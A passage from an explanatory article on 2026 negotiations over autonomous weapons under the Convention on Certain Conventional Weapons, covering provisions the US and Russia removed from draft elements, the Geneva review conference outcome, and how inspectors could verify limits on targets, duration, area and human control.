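A new administration can change all these American rules. Supporters of a treaty want limits that bind states more firmly. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that they want to ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to require such control over all others. Trabucco objects that "meaningful human control" is a vague term with no global consensus behind it.

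States discuss such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that works by consensus. In early September 2026 its expert group completed draft "elements for an instrument", which deal with limits on targets, duration and area and with human control. The United States and Russia had weakened the text in about 15 hours of closed talks at the end, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays the Washington Post's report. The two delegations removed:

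- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a clause on taking ethical considerations into account;
- a provision that a person check certain military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Removing the last provision is understandable if it would have covered missile defence, where there may be no time for a check, but an exemption like the one in the American directive would have been a better remedy. The United States' objection to the first provision is harder to understand, because its own directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated" and the June memorandum requires reliable AI. The United States may be willing to impose these standards on itself but not to let other states judge whether it has met them.

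Neither country supports legally binding rules, according to Nicole van Rooijen of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Russia was one of three states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

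The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on all others. It noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the General Assembly the month before. Under consensus rules, however, a few states can block an agreement that a large majority supports.

### How an inspector could tell

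An armed force could meet each limit in the draft through fixed design, a setting or an order. The convention has no inspectors, but if it did, this choice would determine what they could find.

| Limit | Fixed design | Setting | Order | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A seeker that detects only radar signals | A list of permitted frequencies | "Attack only air defence radars" | The seeker, the stored list, the written order |
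| Duration | A battery that lasts 40 minutes | A timer that ends the search | "Recall it after 20 minutes" | The battery, the timer's log, flight records |
| Area | A range too short to reach a town | A boundary on the map | "Launch only over open sea" | Fuel capacity, the stored map, launch positions |
| Human control | A firing circuit that only an operator can close | Semi-automatic mode | "Do not use automatic mode" | The wiring, the mode log, training records |

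Fixed design is the easiest to inspect but often fits the mission badly. A drone with a 40-minute battery and a speed of 90 kilometres an hour can fly 60 kilometres in any direction, which puts about 11,300 square kilometres within reach. A commander may want it to search within only 5 kilometres, an area of 79 square kilometres. The battery keeps the drone from reaching a town 100 kilometres away, but it allows an area 144 times larger than the mission needs, so protecting a nearby village depends on the map boundary in the software.

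An inspector can check software by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program, with that of an approved version. Checking a random sample would keep the work manageable. If 5 per cent of a large stock of drones had unapproved software, a sample of 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the owner could load the approved version before the inspection and switch back afterwards. A tamper-proof log of every change would make this harder, although a state might refuse to show foreigners the code or the log.

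Orders leave the least physical evidence. An inspector who examined only the hardware of the first Patriots would have found a weapon able to fire by itself, regardless of the US Army's orders to its crews. From training records and interviews, the inspector could learn whether crews took those orders seriously, but not what they would do in a future war.

Human control is difficult to inspect even when the designer has built it in. An inspector can confirm that a firing circuit needs an operator's approval, but not that the operator looks at the target before giving it. Records of response times would be better evidence. If operators approved 490 of 500 attacks within two seconds of seeing the target, their approval was probably a formality. A state is unlikely to give such records to a rival, so its own investigators may have to carry out the most thorough inspections, using the kind of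 target-selection records that the Senate bill would require.
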